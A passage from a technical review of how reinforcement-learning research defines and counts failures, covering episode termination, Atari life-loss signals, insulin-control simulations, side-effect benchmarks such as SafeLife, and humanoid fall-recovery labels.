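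Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, both with and without a penalty of 10 for each failure, and with two earlier safety methods. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, at similar or better task performance. Even with the limit set to 0, quite a few failures occurred. The critic is inaccurate early in training, and it learns to recognize failure from a signal it receives only when the agent fails. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

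For the Laikago, all the comparison methods started from a controller that could already stand. Their fall counts therefore exclude the falls a robot would have while learning to stand, which may cause a large share of the damage to a real robot.

One further experiment used two labels. Before training, the researchers gave each agent 1,000 recorded steps of the car task, each marked as unsafe if the car was in a trap and safe otherwise. When reporting results, they still defined a failure as 25 steps in traps. The extra data significantly reduced failures, probably because it gave the agent a warning at the first step in a trap. In another variant, the car received a penalty for each step in a trap. The researchers describe this setting as easier because the penalties indicate that a failure is approaching.

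### A label with a medical meaning

There is little basis for judging how bad it is for a simulated hopper to lean by 11 degrees, but medical failures are easier to judge. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot produce it. Too little insulin causes long-term complications, and too much can lower blood sugar enough to cause coma or death.

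The experiments used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with 30 virtual patients. Every five minutes, the agent chose an insulin dose based on the past four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, with no information about meals. The reward was the negative of a published risk measure, which equals 25 at blood glucose levels of 70 and 280 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Levels below 70 mg/dL count as low.

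This reward is negative at every step, so an agent can raise its total by ending the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stayed at 70 mg/dL forever would give the agent a total of −25/(1 − 0.99) = −2,500. If the patient's glucose reached a fatal level, the episode would end and the agent would receive no further penalties, so the reward on its own could teach the agent to kill the patient.

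Fox and colleagues countered this with a penalty of 100,000 for any episode in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. In their results, they counted a ten-day test run as a catastrophic failure only if glucose dropped below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is highly unlikely. In a subset of six patients, the penalty reduced these failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of runs.

The fall is large, and the label has a meaning outside the simulator, but it marks only the most extreme harm. A patient whose glucose dropped to 20 mg/dL would not count as a failure, though that is far below the paper's threshold for low glucose. The label can also overcount failures. Unlike real people, the virtual patients never eat in response to low blood sugar, so some of the recorded catastrophes would have been avoidable in life. The agent's sensor readings also don't go below 40 mg/dL, so the label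 depends on a true glucose value in the simulator that the agent never observes.

A third threshold, used to choose which version of each trained agent to test, mattered even more than the penalty. Training produced many versions of each agent. When the researchers tested the last version, almost half of all test runs ended in catastrophe. When they tested the version with the lowest risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth did. When they first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL on those data, the rate dropped to 0.07%. A standard non-learning controller, of the type in many commercial devices, had a rate of 0.12%.

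For agents adapted from one patient to another, Fox and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus of 100 per step. Thomas and colleagues had removed the same kind of bonus from the robots' rewards. By the formula above, the bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 10,000, a tenth of the original. The adapted agents failed in 0.22% of runs, three times as often as agents trained from scratch. The smaller penalty may have contributed, but the adapted agents also had much less training on their own patients.

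The length of a run affects the reported failure rate. The same agents had 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs and five in 9,000 three-day runs. Fox and colleagues conclude that longer runs have a higher failure rate, which is true per run, but most of the difference comes from the longer exposure. The ten-day runs had about one failure per 4,500 simulated days, and the three-day runs had about one per 5,400.

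### Thresholds in current simulators

Current tools keep the early ending as a failure signal but leave the user to define more of it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises anyone who loads a new robot to set the healthy height range to suit it. Its example puts ANYmal, a four-legged robot, into the Ant environment with a range of 0.48 to 0.68 metres, a quarter as wide as the Ant's default. With the default range, the robot could sink to 0.2 metres without a recorded failure.

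In an example from the mujocolab documentation, a robot counts as "fallen" when its tilt exceeds a limit that the user sets, here 1.0.

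## What happens to learning when the failure label also ends the episode?

In most of the games and simulators described so far, a failure, or the last of several, also ends the episode. This changes what the agent learns, even without a penalty for failing.

### Why an ending teaches

When a failure ends the episode, the learning target includes only the last reward, so all future reward counts as zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned.

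Suppose a robot at the edge of a platform can step back or step off, and stepping off ends the episode. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the last one, and can continue forever if it stays on the platform. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for staying on forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

| Reward per step | Target for stepping back | Target for stepping off | What the robot learns |
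|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | 1 | To avoid the edge |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing about the edge |
| −1 | −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100 | −1 | To step off at once |

In a task that never ends, subtracting 2 from every reward would lower every policy's total equally, so the best policy would stay the same. Here, stepping off the platform ends the episode, so the same subtraction makes a robot that avoided the edge head for it. If the software recorded that step as a truncation, the robot would add its estimate of future reward from the state below. If that estimate was similar to the one for the platform, the robot would have no reason to prefer either action.

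*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result. AIμ, an idealized agent, is given the true probability of each possible next observation. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. If they add up to 0.9, for example, the agent has a 10% chance of dying on that step. Expected reward is a sum over the observations that can occur, so death contributes nothing to it. The paper shows that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

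With non-negative rewards, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a value above zero. With negative rewards, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Neither result requires a programmer to define death for the agent.

Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a related agent that has to learn how its environment works. AIXI experiences only the steps that it survives, so its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. Benchmark agents avoid this problem because the software restarts them after each failure and keeps a record of it.

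The sign of the reward can also distort a benchmark. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two diagnostic tasks with three states each. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in the task EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, where the agent should end the episode immediately. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Many imitation programs wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, so the sign of the learned reward determines whether the agent prolongs episodes or cuts them short. In a task where survival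 is the goal, an implementation biased towards long episodes would score well even if it had learned little from the expert, which Freire and colleagues call "spuriously high" performance.

### Ending Atari training at a lost life

Bellemare and colleagues published the first benchmark results on the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013, using episodes that ended only when the game was over. In their 2015 paper on the DQN, Mnih and colleagues treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training but let test games run to the end. They mentioned this choice only briefly.

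In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) found that ending an episode when the agent lost a life was essential to reproducing the DQN results. They trained agents for 50 million steps with and without these life-loss endings. In Breakout, the agent trained with them improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent trained with life-loss endings did significantly better throughout.

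Treating a lost life as a termination trains the agent to expect no further reward, which is wrong if the player has lives left. Because almost all Atari rewards are positive, this usually makes losing a life seem worse than it is. Suppose a player with two spare lives would earn 50 more discounted points after losing one. The correct future value is 50, but the life-loss target sets it to 0. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes agents trained this way as naturally risk averse. Its own agents trained without this ending because they learned partly from an expert player who kept playing after losing a life.

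The error has some merit as a safety signal because it makes the agent treat each life as if it were the last. This is closer than the game's own rules to a failure that is unacceptable even once. But the error can also misrepresent the game. Roderick and colleagues found it hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would lose a life, but the Seaquest agents with intrinsic fear may have found one by trading lives for points.

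They also raised two theoretical objections. First, each new "episode" begins wherever the last life ended, so its starting state depends on how well the agent has played. In Breakout, a good player starts the second life with fewer bricks. Second, a real robot may have no signal like the loss of a life, so a method that relies on one may not transfer.

Machado and colleagues advised researchers to use only the game-over signal to end episodes. They wanted agents to rely on as little game-specific information as possible, and they cited a 2016 finding by Bellemare and colleagues that ending episodes when a life is lost can reduce performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeated the advice for the same reason.

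The published versions of the agents DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN all ended an episode when the agent lost a life. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made game over the default ending in *Dopamine*, a software package that includes these agents, and compared the two settings over five runs. The choice could change reported performance dramatically, though it mattered less for DQN than for its successors. Ending episodes at the loss of a life improved scores in some of the simpler games but harmed performance in other games, which they attribute to the agent's inability to learn the true consequences of losing a life.

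Both settings remained in use. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) ended episodes at game over in its main experiments and repeated some with episodes that ended at each lost life. Several learners take turns controlling the game, each for a whole episode, so shorter episodes make it less likely that one learner will play for a long stretch while the others wait. Changing when episodes end can therefore affect which data an agent collects as well as the values it learns from them.

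*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the life-loss signal matters for a much stronger descendant of the DQN. It tested "life information", which records a termination in the agent's memory at each lost life but lets the game continue. The agent can then experience later parts of the game while learning that losing a life is bad. The table gives the agent's scores on five games after 200 million frames.

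| Game | Score without life information | Score with life information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | 3.0 |
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | 2.6 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | 1.4 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | 1.03 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 1.0 |

Double Dunk is a basketball game without lives, so the signal added no information there. Across the five games, the average score, excluding the extremes, rose from 7.7 to 12.2 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The researchers conclude that results with life information cannot be validly compared with results without it.

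Comparing two agents when only one has life information can also understate the difference between them. PQN, a rival method, scored 3.9 with life information, after twice as many frames as the new agent. The new agent scored twice as high without life information and more than three times as high with it.

All of these comparisons measure points rather than lives lost. They show that ending the episode on failure strongly affects learning, but not how much it reduces deaths.

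### The ending as leaked information

Researchers who study learning without a task reward have a different reason to distrust the end-of-episode signal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, using only a curiosity reward. Each agent predicted what would happen next, and its reward was the size of its error.

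"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" argues that an end-of-episode signal can leak information about the real task. In Breakout, an agent that receives 1 point for every step alive and nothing for its score still achieves a high score, because a player breaks bricks by keeping the ball in play. The paper's curious agents are rewarded with a squared prediction error, which is never negative, so ending the episode at death would have given them the same incentive to survive, even if surviving taught them nothing new.

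Burda and colleagues therefore removed the termination signal, so that a death became an ordinary step leading to the start of a new game. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because it returned them to the opening of the game, which was familiar and easy to predict and so brought little reward. An agent can thus lose few lives even without a safety penalty or a termination signal.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed the signal for a similar reason. Its agents were supposed to learn a task only from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, but episode endings also carried information about the task. In the robot tasks, the researchers replaced the endings with a penalty for leaving the allowed range, and the agent had to learn this penalty from feedback. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, though the game still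 restarted.

### Ending the episode as a safety method

Other researchers have used the lesson deliberately. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, convert a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending the episode when its total cost exceeds the limit. If $b_t$ is the cost so far and $d$ the limit, the new reward is

$$r'_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } b_t \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > d, \end{cases}$$

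where $r_e$ is a reward for the termination itself. They prove that the best policy of the new problem is also the best policy of the original one if $r_e$ is low enough. A policy that respects the limit earns the same in both problems. A policy that breaks it keeps only what it earned before the violation, plus $r_e$, and a sufficiently low $r_e$ makes that worse than obeying.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment. With randomness, the two problems differ because the original limit applies to the average over episodes, whereas the termination rule applies to each episode.

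The proof also concerns only the best policy, not how an agent learns it. In one of the paper's test mazes, the agent has 32 steps to reach a goal without touching lava. It earns 30 points for each step at the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. An agent that has not yet found the goal loses 3.2 points by wandering until time runs out. If $r_e$ were 0, it would lose only 0.5 by walking into lava on the fifth step, so lava would be the better choice based on its experience so far.

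Ending episodes early also leaves the agent with less to learn, because it does not need to know how to behave in states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues quantify this benefit for a simple class of deterministic problems in which the agent cannot leave the unsafe states. They measure learning by regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. With 1,000 states, 400 of them unsafe, the worst-case regret is at least 1,000/601 (about 1.7) times as high without early endings as with them.

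When the failure label ends the episode, an agent that keeps triggering it sees little beyond the area around its starting point. The method addresses this by adding a recurrent network that summarizes recent steps. In the maze tests, it succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while TD3, the standard algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 of 10 on each. The network by itself made a large difference when the agent always started from the same place, so termination alone cannot explain the maze results.

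They also tried the strictest version of the rule on tasks that normally allow some cost, including one with a limit of 50 per episode. Ending the episode at the first unit of cost led to lower cost and higher reward than giving the agent the full allowance and telling it how much remained. The strict rule treats every unsafe step as a catastrophe, and it fails if no policy can complete the task without any cost.

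Their walking experiments are the most informative about ordinary benchmarks. They removed the bonus for staying alive from the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks and trained agents with and without the usual rule that a fall ends the episode. Both TD3 and their own method learned to move forward only with this rule. Much of the learning in these tasks therefore depends on it, even for TD3, which has no safety component.

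### Survival learned from missing data

Ending the episode at failure can also affect what an agent learns in offline reinforcement learning, where it trains on a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On several sets of Hopper recordings, the resulting agents still moved well and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the recordings.

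The arithmetic of the platform example implies that a negated reward should make an agent seek a fall. The agent did not, and the value target cannot explain why, because the researchers had removed the terminal steps from the Hopper and Walker data for these runs. They attribute the result to the pessimism of offline algorithms, which give low values to actions whose consequences the recordings do not show. The recordings stop when the robot falls and contain nothing about what happens afterwards, so an agent that avoids unknown consequences also avoids falling, whatever its reward.

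Half Cheetah is a useful check because its episodes never end early and its recordings all have the same length. Except on recordings from expert policies, agents trained there with wrong rewards did no better than simple imitation in most cases. The effect was also weaker on Hopper and Walker recordings from many different policies, which show more ways to stay upright without moving well. It also depended on the algorithm. CQL, one of the five tested, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the Walker data.

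Li and colleagues then used the effect deliberately. They deleted every step with a safety cost from the data for a set of offline safety tasks and trained two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The two algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, which were given all the data and the cost limit, except on tasks that required moving in a circle, where the specialized methods also did poorly.

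### Termination or truncation at an emergency stop

When a supervisor stops a robot, the episode ends even though the robot could have continued. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested how to record such a stop. In one task, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and a simulated expert stops the flight when the agent chooses a poor action. The agent starts with an imperfect policy learned by imitation. The method fine-tunes this policy with a reward of −1 for each stop and a second term that keeps the agent close to the original policy.

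One experiment set the reward for a stop to zero but recorded each stop as a termination. The number of stops fell and the rate of successful landings collapsed, even though the agent had nothing to learn and its policy should have stayed the same. The researchers explain that ending an episode cuts off every other term in the agent's objective, including the one that keeps it close to its starting policy. The ending acted as a penalty, so those terms were probably positive on balance. If they had been negative, the same code might have taught the agent to seek stops.

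Their solution is to record a stop as a truncation. If *e* is 1 when the expert intervenes and 0 otherwise, the target at the end of the flight changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. A stop then subtracts 1 point but no longer removes all future value from the target. Termination would suit a crash that destroys the craft, since the flight cannot continue.

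An agent can avoid stops without completing the task, even with the right target. An earlier method trained agents only to avoid stops. When the supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground, these agents stayed away from the ground, so they had few interventions but did not land. Agents trained with the new method avoided stops and landed, because their starting policy contained information about the task.

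Ending the episode also makes false alarms more harmful than missed failures. Pronovost and colleagues added errors to the supervisor's signal. When false alarms interrupted about 99% of flights that would otherwise have succeeded, their method's landing rate fell from 99% to 61%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, the landing rate fell only to 95%. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts flights and the other counts steps. It is still plausible that false alarms do more harm, because each one removes the rest of the flight from the training data, while a missed stop only weakens the penalty.

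### What a fair baseline needs

An ordinary agent may fail rarely because its environment trained it to avoid failure. The reverse problem arises when only the safety method learns from the failure label. In the Atari experiments of Lipton and colleagues, the fear model learned from every lost life, but the paper's description suggests that episodes for the baseline DQN ended only when the game was over. Mnih and colleagues had trained the original DQN with an episode ending at every lost life. Roderick and colleagues found that this signal alone raised scores in Seaquest, where intrinsic fear also increased reward. A DQN trained with life-loss endings would have been a fairer baseline and might have closed part of the gap.

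The robot experiments of Thomas and colleagues avoided this mismatch because a violation ended the episode for both the ordinary agent and the safe one. They show the effect of the added penalty, but not how often an agent would fall if falling neither ended the episode nor brought a penalty.

Three training runs would separate the effect of ending episodes at failure from the effect of the safety method. The first would train an ordinary agent and let episodes continue after a failure, the second would train the same agent but end episodes at failure, and the third would use the safety method with the same endings. Comparing each run with the one before it would isolate one effect at a time. The first run would have to count each fall once, since a robot lying on the floor could otherwise register a new failure at every step.

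For offline learning, Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They measure the advantage hidden in a set of recordings as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\, 0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained with the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 90, the result is 10. If that agent earns nothing, the result is 1. For the expert recordings of the Hopper and Walker, it was infinite, because even the worst of the three agents reached the estimated best return. The same control could use falls instead of returns: if an agent trained with zero reward falls as rarely as one trained with a safety method, the recordings can account for the low number of falls.

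## Which failures do these labels miss, and which harmless events do they count?

Labels based on lost lives or falls can miss serious failures and count trivial ones. The most detailed evidence on missed failures comes from Atari games, where researchers wrote more specific rules and tested trained agents against them.

### Forty-three rules for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Each property specifies which states count as unsafe. Reading unsafe states directly from the console's memory was difficult even for simple rules, so the labels use three other kinds of information.

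| Source of the label | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Life count | The player must not die | Whether the number of lives is lower than in the previous state |
| Score | In Boxing, the opponent must not knock the player out | Whether the player's negative rewards add up to −100, since a knockout takes 100 hits |
| Screen pixels | In Assault, the player's gun must not overheat | Whether pixels of certain colours appear in certain places |

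The pixel labels took by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes, but they can separate events that change the life counter in the same way. In Assault, the player shoots at alien ships and loses a life when hit by an enemy laser. Firing too often overheats the gun, which also costs a life. Overheating is much easier to avoid, because the player can prevent it by not firing, even on the last frame before it would happen. The life counter falls by one in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent is failing to avoid lasers or failing to avoid overheating.

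Later researchers kept these distinctions. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses separate "hit" and "overheat" labels for Assault. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats three events in Seaquest as distinct failures: an enemy hits the submarine, the oxygen runs out, or the submarine surfaces without a rescued diver on board. *RECREG* (2026) uses the same three. The player loses one life in each case, according to *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

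Specific rules can also cover games that have no lives. In Double Dunk, one property marks a player who steps off the court. In Freeway, another marks a collision with a car, the label that the intrinsic fear experiment on that game needed. The life counter also misses some events in games that do have lives. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues defined the catastrophe as shooting one's own defensive barriers, but the player doesn't lose a life for doing this.

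### What the trained agents did

Giacobbe and Kroening tested seven agents trained with five learning algorithms, including DQN. They created 30 starts for each game by waiting a different number of steps before handing control to the agent. After that, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so one run from each start showed everything the agent would do. An agent satisfied a property only if none of its 30 runs contained an unsafe state.

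Seven agents, each checked against 43 properties, satisfied the property in 72 of 301 combinations, or 24%. Twenty-four properties were violated by every agent, and only four had no violations. The results did not match the researchers' sense of which properties were difficult. Some agents satisfied properties that forbid dying, which are hard for people to meet, but every agent let the gun in Assault overheat.

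One unsafe state in 30 runs is enough for a violation, but in most combinations the agent was safe either in all 30 runs or in none, so these totals mostly do not reflect rare slips. A DQN agent violated at least 26 of the properties in every run, and an agent trained with IQN, a newer algorithm, violated at least 21. The claim in the paper's conclusion that violations are relatively rare fits these figures only if it refers to the share of moments within a run, not the share of runs.

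The researchers take the all-or-nothing pattern as a sign that chance variation in the game has little effect on their labels. The pattern may also mean that the 30 runs were very similar, because their starts differed only by a short wait.

Agents that scored more points also tended to be safer. The correlation between reward and the share of safe runs was 0.69, so the two measures share about half of their variation. Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers chose the properties. Several are "minimal", meaning an agent must satisfy them to reach even 10% of a human player's score. In Bowling, for example, a throw must not miss all the pins. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied are minimal. Other labels come from the score, which is also the reward. The correlation would probably be weaker for rules about harms that don't lower the score.

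### Judgement in the rules

Giacobbe and Kroening also used the properties to build a shield. They describe their choice of properties as "highly subjective" but believe that a highly reliable agent should satisfy all of them at all times. One Bowling property treats every throw that is not a strike as unsafe. Knocking down nine pins is merely imperfect, but it counts as much in the totals as an overheated gun. The figures of 24 and 72 would therefore be different if the list left out such rules.

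The library also labels the terminal state of every game safe. The robot simulators instead treat an early ending as the failure, and intrinsic fear penalizes every ending. The library's convention is sensible for Atari, because a game can end in a win or when time runs out.

The convention favours agents that lose quickly, because no violation can occur after the game ends. An agent that lost all its lives to enemy fire in the first ten seconds of Assault would violate the property about dying, but it might satisfy the one about overheating because it had fired so few shots. Read literally, the convention also does not count the loss of the last life if the game ends on the same step. This would matter only in a run with a single life, because losing an earlier life would already have made the run unsafe.

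### Failures that no signal marks

The Half Cheetah has no failure rule, so an agent that falls over can still complete every episode without a recorded failure. Irpan (2018), in an essay on the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning, describes a cheetah that learned to travel forward lying on its back. His best guess is that the agent first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it reliably landed on its back, he suggests, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running.

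Researchers who wanted such a record had to define failure themselves, and they chose different events. Thomas and colleagues ended the episode when the cheetah's head touched the ground. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels a state irreversible when the cheetah has rotated by more than 120 degrees, because its software sets the robot upright only when the agent requests a reset. Only the first rule counts a cheetah that stumbles onto its nose and keeps running as a failure. The second rule also counts a cheetah that slides along on its back, which the first counts only if its head touches the ground.

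The cheetah in Brax, another simulator, is a subtler case. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), it usually runs by pushing off from its back knee instead of its feet. This could damage a real robot, depending on how its knees are built, but neither rule would label it a failure.

Labels based only on the robot's state also miss damage to its surroundings. Irpan describes a friend's simulated arm that was supposed to reach a point above a table. The software defined the point relative to the table, which was not fixed to the floor. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the arm. A check on the arm's own position would have recorded a success. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video, but the mechanism is simple enough to be credible.

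*ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue with a real robot. It trained a humanoid to get up after falling beneath an obstacle. In one test, the robot lay under a rigid equipment case and tipped it aside to make room to stand. Training penalized stalled joints, which concern the robot's own body. That is enough for a laboratory test, but in a workplace someone would also need to record what happened to the case and to anyone standing next to it.

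### Side effects

Toppled tables and equipment are side effects, or changes to the environment that the task did not call for. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of nine simple games on a grid, introduced a small test for them. In each game, the agent receives an ordinary reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it achieved the goal safely (DeepMind, 2017).

In the side-effects game, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. The reward does not depend on the box's position, but the hidden function deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for two routes.

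| Route | Reward the agent receives | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down, pushing the box into a corner | 45 | 35 |
| A detour that pushes the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximizes reward takes the direct route and gains 2 points, but incurs a hidden penalty of 10. Episodes on the direct route and on the alternative both end at the goal, so a label based on early endings would mark neither as a failure.

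Elsewhere in the suite, the same label would count one harm and miss another. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) notes that the episode ends when the agent enters water but continues when a vase falls off a conveyor belt and breaks. Both events could be unacceptable for a household robot.

The hidden function works well because its designers knew that only one box mattered. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a less predictable test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create cells and destroy them. The agent earns points by building certain patterns or removing red ones, and it should leave green and yellow patterns alone.

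*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) contrasts SafeLife with gridworlds, where each level has one possible side effect, which appears immediately. SafeLife levels have many possible side effects, and their consequences can spread chaotically over time. Just by walking through a pattern, the agent may cause it to collapse or grow out of control long afterwards.

Measuring how much an agent disturbs its environment takes more than a yes-or-no label. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a score that uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the green cells at the end of the episode with those that would have been there without the agent. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores 0, and each disturbed pattern typically adds about 4.

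*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that SafeLife keeps the simulation running after the episode ends and averages over the extra steps to include delayed effects. A benchmark that stops at the end of the episode would miss harm that develops later.

Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that released the SafeLife benchmark, describes the first results in *Introducing SafeLife*. Its researchers trained agents on five kinds of task and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each. Agents trained on reward alone could do the task well and still wreck the level. One cleared away nearby green patterns before building its own, and another learned that the fastest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything.

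The researchers then tried a crude safety signal, a penalty whenever a cell changed from its starting state. On boards where nothing moves by itself, the agent that removed red cells became slower and left some of them, but it did not damage the green ones. The agent that built patterns became too cautious to finish its task. On boards with patterns that change by themselves, the penalty also counted changes that the agent had not caused. These false alarms taught the agent to first destroy the cells that generate yellow patterns, which it should have left alone, and then remove red cells without taking care to spare the green ones.

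### Deaths and postures that do little harm

False alarms are also common in the simpler labels. In many games, a death only sets the player back. In Breakout, for example, the player continues with one fewer life and the wall as it was. Roderick and colleagues defend using lost lives in training partly because many first-time players know that losing a life is bad. This is a good reason to use the signal to teach an agent to play well, but it doesn't show that each lost ball resembles an unacceptable outcome.

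For robots, false alarms come mostly from the thresholds that end an episode. Researchers have used several such rules for the four-legged Ant. The default only requires the torso to stay between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) uses a minimum of 0.31 metres, taken from a different software library, and suggests that this limit makes the robot walk instead of roll, which is a matter of style rather than harm. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) changed the rule to let the Ant recover from a fall, so the episode ends only when the robot has been upside down for one second, with its torso tilted by more than 2.7 radians (about 155 degrees).

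Three simple events show how far these rules differ.

| Rule | Torso dips to 0.25 m and rises again | Robot leaps until its torso is at 1.1 m | Robot lies on its back for two seconds, torso at 0.35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Ant | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| *Language Guided Skill Discovery* | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* | Continues | Continues | Ends |

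The default rule ends the episode when a robot leaps successfully but not when it is stuck on its back. Designers may have good reason to stop a simulation when a robot flies upwards, since this can indicate broken physics. But anyone who counts every early ending as a catastrophe will also count successful leaps.

Height limits also exist partly to make training easier. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, that ending an episode after a fall saves computing time. It also keeps the thrashing that follows from obscuring the value of the good steps before the fall.

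The collection includes an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the limit for a simulated humanoid and used an algorithm that searches for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to slide on its hips, holding its torso and hands off the ground and almost never using its feet. The usual rule would have marked the fall as a failure at once, although the robot went on to move forward effectively. A real humanoid would probably damage its casing by sliding this way, but torso height does not measure that damage, and a robot designed to slide would not be harmed.

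### Robots that get up again

The assumption that a fall is a catastrophe looks weakest in current research on real humanoids. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) calls recovery from falls "a core capability rather than an exceptional case". *Physical AI* (2026), a review, argues that a safety framework should include controlled falling, standing up and resuming the task, rather than assume that a robot never falls. In the robot football competition RoboCup, falls are frequent, and the more serious failure is not getting up. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) describes a robot that cannot get up as "effectively out of play".

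In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to prevent falls where possible, soften the rest and stand up afterwards. When a real Unitree G1 robot running the policy suddenly lost its balance, it turned to land on its side, cushioned the impact with an arm and got up. A fall counter would record this the same way as a rigid drop onto the head.

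A better label can be simple. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* describes training in which a Unitree H1-2 robot repeatedly falls on purpose and stands up again. One of its measures is the rate of "stuck-low" terminations, in which the robot fails to get up. This rate was 0.067 with the full method. It rose to 1.0 when the researchers removed both the rewards that guide the robot's balance and the extra information given to the network that evaluates its actions during training. A count of falls would hardly distinguish the two versions, because the training makes both fall.

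A robot that gets back up after a fall can still have injured someone on the way down. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) treats reducing the impact and regaining a stable stance as two parts of the problem. Lu and colleagues also note that a robot under an obstacle can make its position worse by trying to stand before it has cleared some space. Recording the force of impact, what the robot hit and whether it got up would be more informative than counting falls, but only whether it got up is easy to reduce to a yes or no.

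### One mark for very different events

The rules in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross rough terrain, show how much a single ending can cover. An episode ends if any of these conditions holds:

- The time limit runs out.
- The robot goes beyond the edge of the terrain.
- The torso touches something with a force above 1 newton.
- The body tilts by more than 1 radian.
- The body sinks below 0.5 metres.

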